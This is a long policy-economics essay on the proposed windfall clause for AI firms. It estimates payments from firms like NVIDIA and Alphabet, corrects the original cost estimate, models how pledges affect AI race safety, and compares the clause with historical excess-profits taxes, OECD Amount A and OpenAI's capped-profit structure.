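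Small payments would do little to stop a firm from selling an AI unit to put it beyond the recipient's reach. They help prove that the firm meant its promise, but a dispute over the sale would be about how much the unit was worth. Requiring the firm to report its sales and exclusive licenses of important AI systems each year would be more useful, since the recipient could object before the assets were gone.

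A dispute over a small payment could also show whether a court would enforce the clause. If a signatory refused to pay $1 million and the recipient sued and lost, the loss would be embarrassing, but drafters would still have time to repair the contract for other signatories. The case would not resolve how to value a lost chance of a windfall.

### What the practice would consist of

A first payment could show how much the amount owed depends on the way profit and GWP are measured. NVIDIA would have owed about $233 million for the year to January 2026, based on the pre-tax profit in its *Form 8-K* (2026). That profit included $8.9 billion of gains on shares in other companies. Excluding them would have cut the payment by $89 million, or 38%. Using the IMF's October 2025 estimate of GWP instead of its April 2026 estimate would have added about $10 million.

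These disputes are manageable at a rate of 1%. At 20%, the same share gains would be worth almost $1.8 billion, and both sides would spend heavily on lawyers. Settling the rule early would help, provided that the clause makes each settlement binding in later years. Otherwise a firm could concede a point and reopen it once more money was at stake.

The payment would hardly affect NVIDIA. It equals about 14 hours of the company's pre-tax profit, or a tenth of the $2.3 billion it earned in interest. NVIDIA returned $41.1 billion to shareholders in the same year.

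The sum is also small beside ordinary corporate giving. It is 0.16% of pre-tax profit, while a typical Fortune 500 company gives 1%, which would be $1.4 billion for NVIDIA. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $446.7 million in cash. A firm could therefore meet its early obligation by relabeling donations it already makes. That would prove very little, so the clause should require the firm to pay the recipient named in the contract rather than charities it chooses.

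With $233 million, the recipient could seriously test distributing money in a region where many people had lost their jobs. It could give $1,000 each to more than 200,000 people there, and learn how to identify them, prevent fraud and handle complaints. The sum would be too small to test a worldwide payment, because eight billion people would each get about three cents.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to design such procedures more fairly when little money is at stake, because they will argue about what works rather than protect their own share. This is plausible, though governments that expect much larger payments later might fight over the rules from the start.

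A recipient can also exist without any payments from signatories. By late 2024, the Future of Life Institute was turning its Windfall Trust project into a separate nonprofit. The institute had been researching the trust's legal structure, investment principles, payment methods and governance, aiming to eventually provide a basic income for everyone, starting with the most economically vulnerable. Early payments would give such a body money to distribute, but donors can pay for the design work.

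### Who would pay now

Saudi Aramco would have owed about $253 million for 2018 even on its after-tax profit, although O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that no existing firm would owe anything. The error matters because it is easier to persuade a board to accept a promise that costs nothing today than one that requires a payment in the first year.

The table applies the 1% rate to Aramco in 2018 and to more recent results from four firms in the AI industry. It compares results for part of 2026 with that year's forecast GWP of about $128 trillion, so those amounts could still change.

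| Firm and period | Profit before tax | Share of GWP | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2018 | $212.8 billion | 0.248% | $1.27 billion |
| NVIDIA, year to January 2025 | $84.0 billion | 0.075% | Nothing |
| NVIDIA, year to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.120% | $233 million |
| NVIDIA, six months to July 2026 | $141.4 billion | 0.110% | About $130 million so far |
| Alphabet, first nine months of 2026 | More than $200.9 billion | More than 0.15% | More than $700 million so far |
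| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Loss of $80.7 billion | None | Nothing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | Loss of roughly $11 billion | None | Nothing |

Alphabet's $200.9 billion and Anthropic's loss are after-tax figures. OpenAI's loss is an estimate based on Microsoft's 27% stake, which reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would each owe one cent for every dollar of 2026 pre-tax profit above about $128 billion.

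NVIDIA's payment would rise quickly. In the quarter after its January results, NVIDIA reported adjusted operating income of $53.8 billion, 147% more than a year earlier. If its pre-tax earnings in the last quarter of its current financial year matched what it appears to have earned in the third, its profit for the year would be about $299 billion. It would owe roughly $1.7 billion, seven times as much as the year before. Payments of zero, $233 million and $1.7 billion in three successive years would make it difficult to build an organization that relied on NVIDIA for funding.

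Alphabet would pay, and it develops leading AI models as well as selling cloud services, so the division between firms is not simply one between suppliers and AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI would not pay, even though their whole business is AI and they are obvious candidates for a windfall clause. At the pace of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $33 billion a year. Even if all of it were profit, it would be only about a quarter of the level at which payments begin.

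Lowering the first threshold would not help while a developer is making losses. The clause could bind the developer for ten years without producing a payment, and therefore without any evidence of intent. The developer would also miss most of the practice that small payments were supposed to provide, because its first payment would come only when it was already one of the most profitable companies in the world.

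The developer might then have little time to practice before its payments become large. Suppose GWP stays at $128 trillion and a developer's profit doubles every year, starting at 0.1% of GWP. It owes nothing in the first year, then $1.3 billion, $3.8 billion and $9 billion. In the fifth year its profit is 1.6% of GWP and it owes $165 billion. It would have made only three payments before facing one 18 times as large as the last. That is better than no preparation, but much less than the long period of practice O'Keefe and colleagues seem to have had in mind.

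### A flat yearly minimum

The clause could fill this gap by making every signatory pay a small amount each year, whatever its profit. A payment of $1 million would be about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the same pace. At a discount rate of 10% a year, paying $1 million a year forever would cost a firm about $10 million in today's money.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for a public fund that would acquire shares in AI companies. Such a fund would affect firms at once and get them used to complying, whereas a firm nearing a windfall might resist a clause that had never cost it anything. But an obligation that is sure to apply costs more on average than an unlikely one of the same size. A flat minimum is also sure to apply, but it is so small that this objection has little force.

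However, a fixed sum would prove less than a payment under the formula. A firm's lawyers could describe $1 million a year as a membership fee, so paying it would show only that the firm was willing to pay $1 million. The firm also would not need to measure its profit or look up GWP, so it would get no practice in doing either.

Drafters could easily fix both weaknesses. They could set the minimum at one hundred-millionth of GWP, about $1.3 million in 2026, so the firm would have to use the official estimate every year. They could also require a signed statement with each payment, giving the firm's profit or loss, its share of GWP, the calculation for every bracket, and an acknowledgment that the 20% and 50% rates remain in force. Ten such statements from a loss-making developer would be stronger evidence than the payments themselves.

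The minimum could work alongside the 1% bracket. If M is the minimum and W(p) is the share of GWP due under the illustrative function, then

Payment = the larger of M and W(p) × GWP

A firm with a loss would owe the minimum payment, M. If M were $1.28 million and GWP were $128 trillion, the formula would replace the minimum once profit was $128 million above the 0.1% threshold. The payment never jumps, so the minimum gives no firm a reason to hold its profit down. NVIDIA and Alphabet would pay the same amount with or without the minimum.

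Replacing the 1% bracket with the minimum would be a mistake. It would save NVIDIA about $232 million on its results for the year to January 2026 and might make highly profitable firms more willing to accept the clause. But a firm just below the windfall threshold would pay $1.3 million instead of about $11.5 billion, and the recipient would not get the chance to handle moderately large sums before very large ones arrived.

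## Estimating the cost of the promise and whether firms would accept it

The small early payments would hardly influence a firm's decision to sign. Its board would worry more about the slight chance of owing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the cost of that chance, in today's money, is not far above what the most generous companies already give away. Their arithmetic contains a mistake, but correcting it changes the estimate far less than assuming that the windfall is closer or more likely.

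### The 2020 estimate

The estimate uses the example of a firm that could owe $488.12 billion for 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that in 2019 the firm has a 1% chance, which they call optimistic, of earning enough to owe that sum. If it does, it would owe the same sum every year from then on. Otherwise it would owe nothing.

A company would much rather pay in 2060 than now, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Future payments are therefore discounted at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors expect from internet software companies. At that rate, the payments are worth $64.93 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of having to make them has an expected cost of $649 million. Gilead's 2015 donations came to $414 million in 2010 dollars, so the promise would cost about 1.6 times as much.

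To get these figures, O'Keefe and colleagues multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. But at a return of 10%, a firm needs about 91 cents now to pay a dollar next year, not 90, so the usual method divides by 1.1 instead. The difference between the two methods compounds over the 41 years.

| Method | Value in 2019 of $1 due in 2060 | Value of all payments | Cost of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
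| Multiply by 0.9 each year | 1.3 cents | $64.9 billion | $649 million |
| Divide by 1.1 each year | 2.0 cents | $107.9 billion | $1.08 billion |

The corrected cost, $1.08 billion, is 2.6 times what Gilead gave in one year. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the $1.08 billion is the total cost of a permanent promise. At a 10% discount rate, it is equivalent to paying about $108 million a year forever, or about a quarter of Gilead's giving in that one year.

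Inflation may matter more. Investors' expected return normally includes inflation, but the payments are in 2010 dollars, which exclude it. If two percentage points of the 10% were inflation, the right discount rate would be about 7.8%, and the expected cost would rise to about $3 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise can be worth much more to the public than it costs the firm, because the public should not discount the future as steeply as shareholders do. A lasting concentration of wealth and power, for example, is almost as harmful if it starts later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the same 1% chance of the payments would be worth about $111 billion in 2019, roughly a hundred times what it costs the firm at 10%.

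### Nearer dates and better odds

A board considering the clause in 2026 might reasonably use different numbers. The table assumes that GWP stays at $128 trillion and that a windfall would bring the firm profits of 2% of GWP every year, so it would owe about $268 billion a year forever. The discount rate is still 10%.

| Years until the first payment | Cost if the windfall is certain | 1% chance | 5% chance | 20% chance |
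|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $169 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion | $34 billion |
| 20 | $437 billion | $4.4 billion | $22 billion | $87 billion |
| 10 | $1.13 trillion | $11 billion | $57 billion | $227 billion |
| 5 | $1.83 trillion | $18 billion | $91 billion | $365 billion |

The promise costs a firm with a 20% chance of a windfall in five years more than 200 times as much as it costs a firm with a 1% chance in thirty years. These figures are probably too low for a firm that reaches 2% of GWP, because its payments would grow with the world economy. If GWP and the firm's profit both grew by 4% a year, the costs in the ten-year row would be about two and a half times as large.

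A firm that only just reached the windfall threshold, however, would owe about $11.5 billion a year, and every figure in the table would be 23 times smaller. The size of the windfall matters as much as its probability. A board that thought its company had a good chance of earning 1% of GWP could still find the clause cheap if it saw little chance of earning much more.

In every cell of the table, the clause's expected cost is about 10% of the firm's expected windfall profits. The cost to shareholders therefore depends on how much those profits contribute to the company's value. If they make up 1% of its value, the clause costs shareholders about 0.1% of what they own. The loss is close to 10% if windfall profits make up most of the company's value, as they might for a leading AI developer.

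O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking". They add that willingness to sign should indicate weak prospects, since directors who expect a windfall soon have the most to lose. The clause could therefore end up with the signatories least likely to earn a windfall. One remedy they mention is to ask less of firms that are more likely to succeed. But to keep the expected cost the same, a firm with five times the chance of a windfall would have to promise payments a fifth as large, so the firms most likely to succeed would promise the least.

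### How a Delaware court would judge the cost

A shareholder could sue the directors for promising to give away the company's money. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule to such decisions, which means a judge will not second-guess directors who had no personal stake in the decision, informed themselves reasonably, and rationally believed that it was in the company's interest. For donations, the courts also require the amount to be reasonable, and they treat the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a "helpful guide".

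American courts have been lenient about corporate gifts. In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a settlement that let a company pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. The two sides disagreed about whether the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court ruled without settling the question. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case of an American court striking down a corporate gift.

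A large windfall payment could still exceed anything these courts have approved. Under the illustrative function, a firm with profits equal to 10% of GWP would owe about 18% of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should consider the expected cost when the directors signed, not the eventual payment. They cite a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife after the consultant's death. The Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that the relevant cost was the risk the company accepted when it made the contract. Courts treat stock options the same way, although options can cost shareholders billions if the company succeeds.

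This argument works only while the expected cost is low. Because the 10% guide refers to a single year, the fairest comparison spreads the expected cost evenly over time. The $1.7 billion in the table is equivalent to $169 million a year, or 0.12% of NVIDIA's pre-tax profit for the year to January 2026. The $227 billion for a 20% chance in ten years becomes $22.7 billion a year, or 16%. After the museum case, a judge might accept even that, but the directors could no longer say they had promised almost nothing. The guide doesn't help an AI developer that is losing money, because 10% of its taxable income is zero. Its directors would have to compare the cost with the value of the whole company.

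They would also need to show what the company gets in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that governments will tax or seize the profits. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. Much of that gap may have other causes, and AI researchers with several rival offers are unlikely to accept a cut of that size. But a small saving could be enough while the windfall is remote. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on wages could recover $169 million by paying 3.4% less, but its entire wage bill would not cover $22.7 billion.

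### A model of the race

Directors might have a stronger reason to sign if the clause made a disaster less likely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it could. They add a windfall clause to a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

Each firm in the model has a *capability*, which measures how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a level of *safety* between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins.

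Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Enmity* measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, losing safely is as good as winning, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.6, a safe loss is worth 0.4.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its nearest rival's and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. Winning would then be worth about 0.2 to the rival. Losing is also worth 0.2, because there is a 0.5 chance of avoiding disaster and a safe loss is worth 0.4. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the rival would do better to overtake it. The general rule, when each firm knows the others' capabilities, is

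Winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The clause adds two quantities. The *pledged share*, τ, is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. *Donation enmity*, d, measures how firms feel about the donations. At 0, they value a donated dollar as highly as a dollar of their own profit, and at 1 they think it as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the race by replacing enmity with a lower figure:

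Effective enmity = enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

If donation enmity is 0.4, a 50% pledge reduces enmity from 0.6 to 0.375 (0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8). The winner's safety rises to 0.8 (0.3 ÷ 0.375). The table lists the results for other pledges in the same race.

| Pledged share | Winner's safety | Value to winner | Value to loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
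| 62.5% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The winner does best by pledging 62.5%, even though it cares less about the donations than about its own profit. It gives up much of the prize but no longer runs a 50% risk of losing everything. A larger pledge would cost the winner money without adding any safety.

The clause makes the race safer because losers also value what the donations achieve, which makes losing less bad. Taking money from the winner would not do this by itself. If firms thought the donations were as bad as a disaster, d would be 1, effective enmity would equal ordinary enmity, and safety would not change.

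### What the model finds, and on what conditions

Bova and colleagues first consider firms that sign before they know who is ahead. Their main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5, and a random capability between 0 and 2 for each firm. Promising the whole prize guarantees full safety, and both firms expect to gain from this if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

Firms accept a clause more readily when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from avoiding a disaster. With five firms instead of two, they would pledge everything even at a donation enmity of 0.67, which is higher than their enmity toward each other. They would therefore sign even though they would rather have a rival win than have the prize given away. Higher enmity between firms and closer capabilities have a similar effect.

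"More dangerous" here means more competitive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead varies how likely a disaster becomes when AI capabilities outpace safety. In its model of two profit-maximizing firms, the only stable outcome of the kind studied is racing when that risk is low and holding back when it is high, while either can happen at intermediate levels. Firms that feared a disaster enough might therefore slow down without a clause, and a clause would be most useful when the danger was serious but not obvious enough to stop the race.

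Bova and colleagues' most doubtful claim is that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Suppose the two firms in the main example have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.4. The winner then gets 0.6. Without the clause, it would get more than 0.6 whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, and any pledge makes it worse off.

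Bova and colleagues accept that such a leader gains nothing. They base their conclusion mainly on a different comparison, in which firms with known capabilities can often agree on some clause, usually a weaker one. That is a reason to expect renegotiation, but it doesn't show that a leader would keep its original promise. For that, the clause would have to be enforceable against a firm that wanted to leave.

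Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that lawyers could achieve this, in a 2020 critique that Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike argued that a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year, perhaps a million times what anyone had spent drafting it. The incentive would be weaker under the illustrative function, because with GWP at $128 trillion the firm would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to escape. That is still far more than any recipient could spend, although a commenter on the post pointed out that extra spending on lawyers eventually achieves little. O'Keefe proposed making the firm pay the recipient's legal fees.

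The results also depend on several simplifying assumptions:

- every competitor signs, because the clause takes effect only when all of them have joined;
- all firms feel the same about the donations, whoever wins;
- a disaster hurts every firm equally;
- no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

The last condition excludes a company like NVIDIA, which could conceivably reach the threshold by selling chips without developing the most dangerous systems itself.

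### Why the illustrative function would change the race only slightly

The model uses one flat pledge with no brackets, so its closest equivalent under the illustrative function is the average rate, which is about 10% for a firm earning 2% of GWP. In the worked example, a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Even the 18% average rate for a firm earning 10% of GWP would raise it only to about 0.57. The average rate never reaches 50%, so the function cannot match a 50% pledge.

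A clause cheap enough for firms to sign easily would therefore do little to make the race safer. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the function to share wealth, not to slow competition, so this does not mean it fails at its purpose. But supporters cannot claim both the low cost of the 2020 estimate and the large safety gains of the 2021 model. Bova and colleagues call for further work on modeling the contribution function.

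Small pledges could even deter the leader. If donation enmity were 0.6 instead of 0.4, a 10% pledge would reduce the race's value to the winner from 0.50 to 0.49, because the small gain in safety would not make up for the lost profit. The leader would benefit only from a pledge between about 56% and 83%.

Other models support the idea that a smaller prize would reduce racing, but they consider much bigger changes than a clause that takes a tenth of the profit, which leaves most of the contest in place. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. Removing the contest for commercial leadership eliminates more than 90% of the extra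 risk from racing if going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 69% if it carries a 25% risk. These shares fall if Gan first makes each laboratory take account of the danger it creates for the others.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a firm moves first only if the value of the AI has passed a threshold. Giving the follower 10% of that value raises the threshold by a quarter, and giving it 25% doubles the threshold. The follower in that paper receives the money, whereas under a windfall clause the money goes to other people and a losing firm benefits only to the extent that it cares about them.

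### Investors and firms that do not sign

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that investors might prefer a developer that had made no promise. A signatory's disadvantage in raising money depends on how much of its value comes from a possible windfall. If all of its value came from the chance of earning 2% of GWP, it would have to sell about 12% more shares than a rival that hadn't signed to raise the same amount. If only a tenth of its value came from that chance, it would have to sell about 1% more.

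A 12% disadvantage would not ruin a developer that was well ahead, but it could matter between close competitors that both need to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues' main answer is to let signatories pay in shares, so that new investors' claims can rank ahead of the recipient's. This makes it easier to raise money but not to persuade existing shareholders to sign, because they would still bear the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

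The condition that Bova and colleagues borrow from work on public goods would deal with the problem more directly, because no signatory is at a disadvantage if nobody owes anything until all competitors have signed. But any one firm could then block the agreement, and a new or foreign competitor could enter later without signing. The clause could instead require signatures from only a list of named firms, and suspend their obligations if an unbound rival overtook them. That would protect investors, but the payments would stop just when an unbound firm was about to win.

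Large AI companies can make joint commitments. Gan notes that six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, accepting safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so it committed them to much less than a binding promise of money would. Gan also finds that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every laboratory. A windfall clause with one signatory would probably reduce risk even less, since it doesn't require the signatory to slow down.

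### Who controls the donations

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause could make winning the AI race more attractive to company executives. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits. If the company must donate half its profits and management chooses the causes, the executive can spend 5% personally and direct another 50%. Executives with strong political views might value that control more than the money they gave up, and their rivals would have more to fear from losing.

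The numbers are less extreme under the illustrative function. At 2% of GWP, the executive's own share would fall from 10% of profits to about 9%, and the donations would be about 10% of profits. In 2026, those donations would be worth $268 billion a year, which would still give one person a great deal of influence.

This objection undermines the assumption that all firms feel the same about the donations. In the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, if each firm valued donations it controls as highly as its own profit but thought a rival's donations as bad as a disaster, a 50% pledge would lower the winner's safety from 0.5 to 0.375 instead of raising it to 0.8. If firms instead minded a rival's donations exactly as much as its profits, the pledge would make no difference.

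Larks suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance and having every firm choose the same ones, for example by giving equal cash payments to everyone in the world. A commenter replied that the 2020 report already proposes sending the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no firm was known to have signed a clause and set up such a trust, and that management would have wide discretion over its makeup. Naming an independent recipient in the contract before anyone signs could remove most of that discretion. Larks argued that oversight by the company's own board would help less, because founders of technology companies often control their boards.

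## Comparing other ways to define a windfall

Governments were taxing windfalls a century before anyone proposed a windfall clause. The main taxes compared a firm's profit with its own past profit, the capital invested in it, or its sales, but not with gross world product (GWP). Recent proposals for AI companies are based instead on who owns the shares or how many people have lost their jobs.

The choice of definition can greatly change how much a firm owes. Suppose a firm earns a profit of $600 billion on revenue of $1.5 trillion, its profit averaged $200 billion over the previous four years, and GWP is $120 trillion. Its profit is 0.5% of GWP, so under the illustrative function it owes 1% of the $480 billion above the first threshold, or $4.8 billion. To apply some of the other rules, suppose also that the firm has $1 trillion of invested capital, that its shares are worth $12 trillion,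 and that it is an American company with no business outside AI.

### Profit compared with the firm's own past

In 1915 Britain introduced an excess profits duty of 50% on what a business earned above its pre-war profit. The rate reached 80% in 1917, and Parliament ended the duty in 1921. Using pre-war profit as the baseline roughly separated profit caused by the war from profit the business would have earned anyway, without making anyone prove the cause.

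The United States taxed excess profits in both world wars. In the second, most companies could choose between two definitions of normal profit: 95% of their average earnings from 1936 to 1939, or a percentage of their invested capital. By 1942 the rate on anything above that was 90%, with a tenth of the tax refundable after the war. If the invented firm chose past earnings, it would owe

0.90 × (600 − 0.95 × 200) = $369 billion

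Congress repealed the tax from the start of 1946 and used a milder version during the Korean War. Britain had gone further in 1940, with a rate of 100%. Like Bostrom's fixed ceiling, that rate left firms with no financial reason to earn more or control their costs. In 1941 the government promised to return a fifth of the money after the war.

The European Union used the same idea in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. Under the regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, member states had to charge fossil fuel companies a "solidarity contribution" on top of their ordinary taxes. If Π is a company's taxable profit and A is its average taxable profit over the four financial years from 2018, the minimum charge was

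0.33 × max(0, Π − 1.2 × A)

with A set to zero if the average was a loss. The invented firm would owe 33% of $360 billion, or about $119 billion, which is 25 times what the illustrative function asks. Governments could charge more. Ireland chose a rate of 75%, according to the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament, and at that rate the firm would owe $270 billion.

The contribution had raised €26.15 billion by June 2024 and was expected to raise €28.66 billion in total, slightly more than the original estimate of €25 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025). These totals include similar national taxes that eight countries used instead. Governments spent about €340 billion on energy support in 2022 and 2023, so the expected total would cover only about 8% of the cost.

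Lawsuits over the contribution continued after it expired at the end of 2023. Energy companies in Belgium, Ireland and Italy challenged the national laws that imposed it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearings* lists three of the cases for June 9, 2026. Germany's highest tax court had serious doubts about whether the EU had adopted the regulation lawfully, according to PwC's *Stay of execution of EU energy crisis contribution*. The EU had relied on its emergency powers, and *EU Excess Profits Tax Ultra Vires?* describes a wide debate over whether those powers allow a tax. A windfall clause would avoid this particular dispute because a signatory agrees to the charge before it earns the profit.

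Past profit is a poor guide to what is normal for a fast-growing firm. NVIDIA's pre-tax profit for the year to January 2026 was $141.5 billion, up from an average of about $33 billion over the previous four years. It would have owed about $34 billion under the EU formula, compared with $233 million under the illustrative function. For an AI developer that has always lost money, the baseline is zero, so its first dollar of profit would count as a windfall. Ireland also did not let companies deduct losses from earlier years. A developer could therefore owe a third or more of its profit before its investors had recovered what they spent.

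If the baseline moves, a firm that stays enormous eventually owes nothing. Suppose the invented firm keeps earning $600 billion a year and the formula always uses the previous four years. It would owe $119 billion in the first year, $79 billion in the second, $40 billion in the third and nothing after that, even though it would be as large and powerful as before. The EU and the wartime governments avoided this by using a fixed baseline from before the crisis and ending the tax soon after it. A clause that might not take effect for thirty years has no obvious period to use as a baseline.

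Agence Europe's *Solidarity contribution could distort investment, says European Parliament study* reported that a study for the Parliament's tax subcommittee had warned of this effect. The danger is greatest in risky industries, where profits from a few very good years have to cover losses from many bad ones. Investors who have seen a government take a large part of one good year's profits will expect it to do the same next time.

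### Profit compared with capital or sales

The American tax of the First World War period defined a windfall by return on capital. From 1919 to 1921, a company paid nothing on profit up to 8% of its invested capital (plus a small fixed exemption), 20% on profit between 8% and 20% of capital, and 40% on the rest. With $1 trillion of capital, the invented firm would owe 20% of $120 billion and 40% of $400 billion, or $184 billion.

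Under this rule, a windfall is profit beyond what investors need to make investing worthwhile. A firm that earned the same $600 billion on $7.5 trillion of capital would owe nothing, because its return would be exactly 8%. The rule is appealing in theory, but capital is hard to measure. American law limited how much the value of patents and goodwill could count, and companies disputed valuations with the authorities. Treasury secretaries urged Congress to repeal the tax.

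Return on capital would be even harder to measure for an AI developer, because most of its spending on research, salaries and rented computing counts as an immediate expense rather than as capital. A firm that had spent $500 billion developing a model might show only its offices and computers as assets, which would make its return on capital look extremely high.

Amount A compares profit with sales. It was part of a tax agreement that more than 130 countries reached in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and it covers multinational companies with revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10% of revenue. Its formula is

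Profit reallocated = 0.25 × (profit − 0.10 × revenue)

For the invented firm, this gives 25% of $450 billion, or $112.5 billion. Amount A gives the right to tax this $112.5 billion of profit to the countries where the firm's customers live, and the countries that previously taxed it have to give up that right. If every country taxed profit at 20%, the customers' countries would collect $22.5 billion, the others would lose the same amount, and the firm's total tax would stay the same.

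Like the windfall clause, Amount A aims to send some of the gains from very profitable companies across borders. However, it distributes those gains mostly according to sales, so people too poor to buy much AI would receive little.

The treaty has not taken effect. The OECD published its text in October 2023, but governments missed their target of signing it by the end of June 2024. It needs ratification by countries that hold at least 600 of 999 points, which reflect where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States holds 486, so the others cannot reach 600 without it. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force there.

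A profit margin is also a poor measure of size. If the hypothetical firm made its $600 billion profit on revenue of $6 trillion, its margin would be 10% and Amount A would be zero, even though it would be selling to most of the world. Margins are easy to alter, too. An AI company could lower its margin by buying chips for its customers and reselling them at cost, which would add revenue but no profit.

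### A limit on what investors receive

OpenAI tried a rule based on each investor's returns instead of the company's profits. From 2019, its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Later investors had lower limits, and anything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar version of the windfall function that caps the total dividends each share can earn. Once a share reached its cap, its dividends would go to the clause's beneficiaries. They like that this would stop a few lucky shareholders from becoming immensely rich, but note that it would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend. Those shareholders might still vote but would have no financial reason to care whether the company did well.

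How long investors take to reach a profit cap depends heavily on how much money the company has raised. Suppose the invented firm pays its whole profit to early investors who put in $10 billion with a 100-times cap. They would reach the limit of $1 trillion after 20 months. If they had put in $100 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion and would take almost 17 years to reach. As AI became more expensive to develop, a cap set as a multiple of investment became harder to reach.

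OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a simplified version of the old arrangement, investors together receive everything up to a capped amount C, and the nonprofit receives everything after that. If the company eventually pays out a total of D, where D is at least C, the nonprofit gets D − C under the old arrangement and 0.26 × D under the new one. The two are equal when D is about 1.35 times C. Below that, the nonprofit does better with shares. If D is ten times C, the nonprofit would have received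 9C under the cap but receives 2.6C from its stake, before counting the warrant. The exchange therefore helped the nonprofit in ordinary outcomes but cost it most in the extreme one, the only outcome a windfall clause is meant for. It took place six years after OpenAI introduced the cap, well before any investor had come near the limit.

### Payment in shares

O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall function based on a company's market value "especially promising" because managers cannot easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. It would also apply to a firm that reinvests everything it earns.

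The drawback is that the firm might owe money it does not have. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A yearly charge of 1% of market value would have cost it almost $10 billion while it was making a loss.

A market-value rule would also need its own percentage thresholds. The invented firm's profit is 0.5% of GWP, but its shares are worth 10% of GWP because the price reflects many years of expected profit. At 20 times profit, a firm at the 1% windfall threshold would be worth 20% of GWP. If investors became more optimistic and paid 40 times profit, a firm would reach that market value with a profit of 0.5% of GWP.

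Paying in shares solves the cash problem. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm could promise to create new shares for a nonprofit if its profit or market value passed a set level. For the nonprofit to own a fraction s of a company that has N shares, the company has to issue

New shares = N × s ÷ (1 − s)

If a firm has 100 shares, it must issue about 5.3 new ones to create a 5% stake. One way to arrange this is a contingent convertible bond, which turns into shares when a stated event occurs. Banks issue such bonds to protect themselves in a crisis, but this bond would convert when the firm achieved windfall profits. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund is similar in that it could receive more shares as the company's value rises.

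A single conversion would create a notch. If the bond turned into 5% of the company as soon as profit reached 1% of GWP, one extra dollar of profit could make a firm worth $24 trillion hand over $1.2 trillion of shares. Converting in many small steps would avoid this. After conversion, nobody would need to calculate a payment each year, and the nonprofit would keep its shares even if profit later fell below the threshold.

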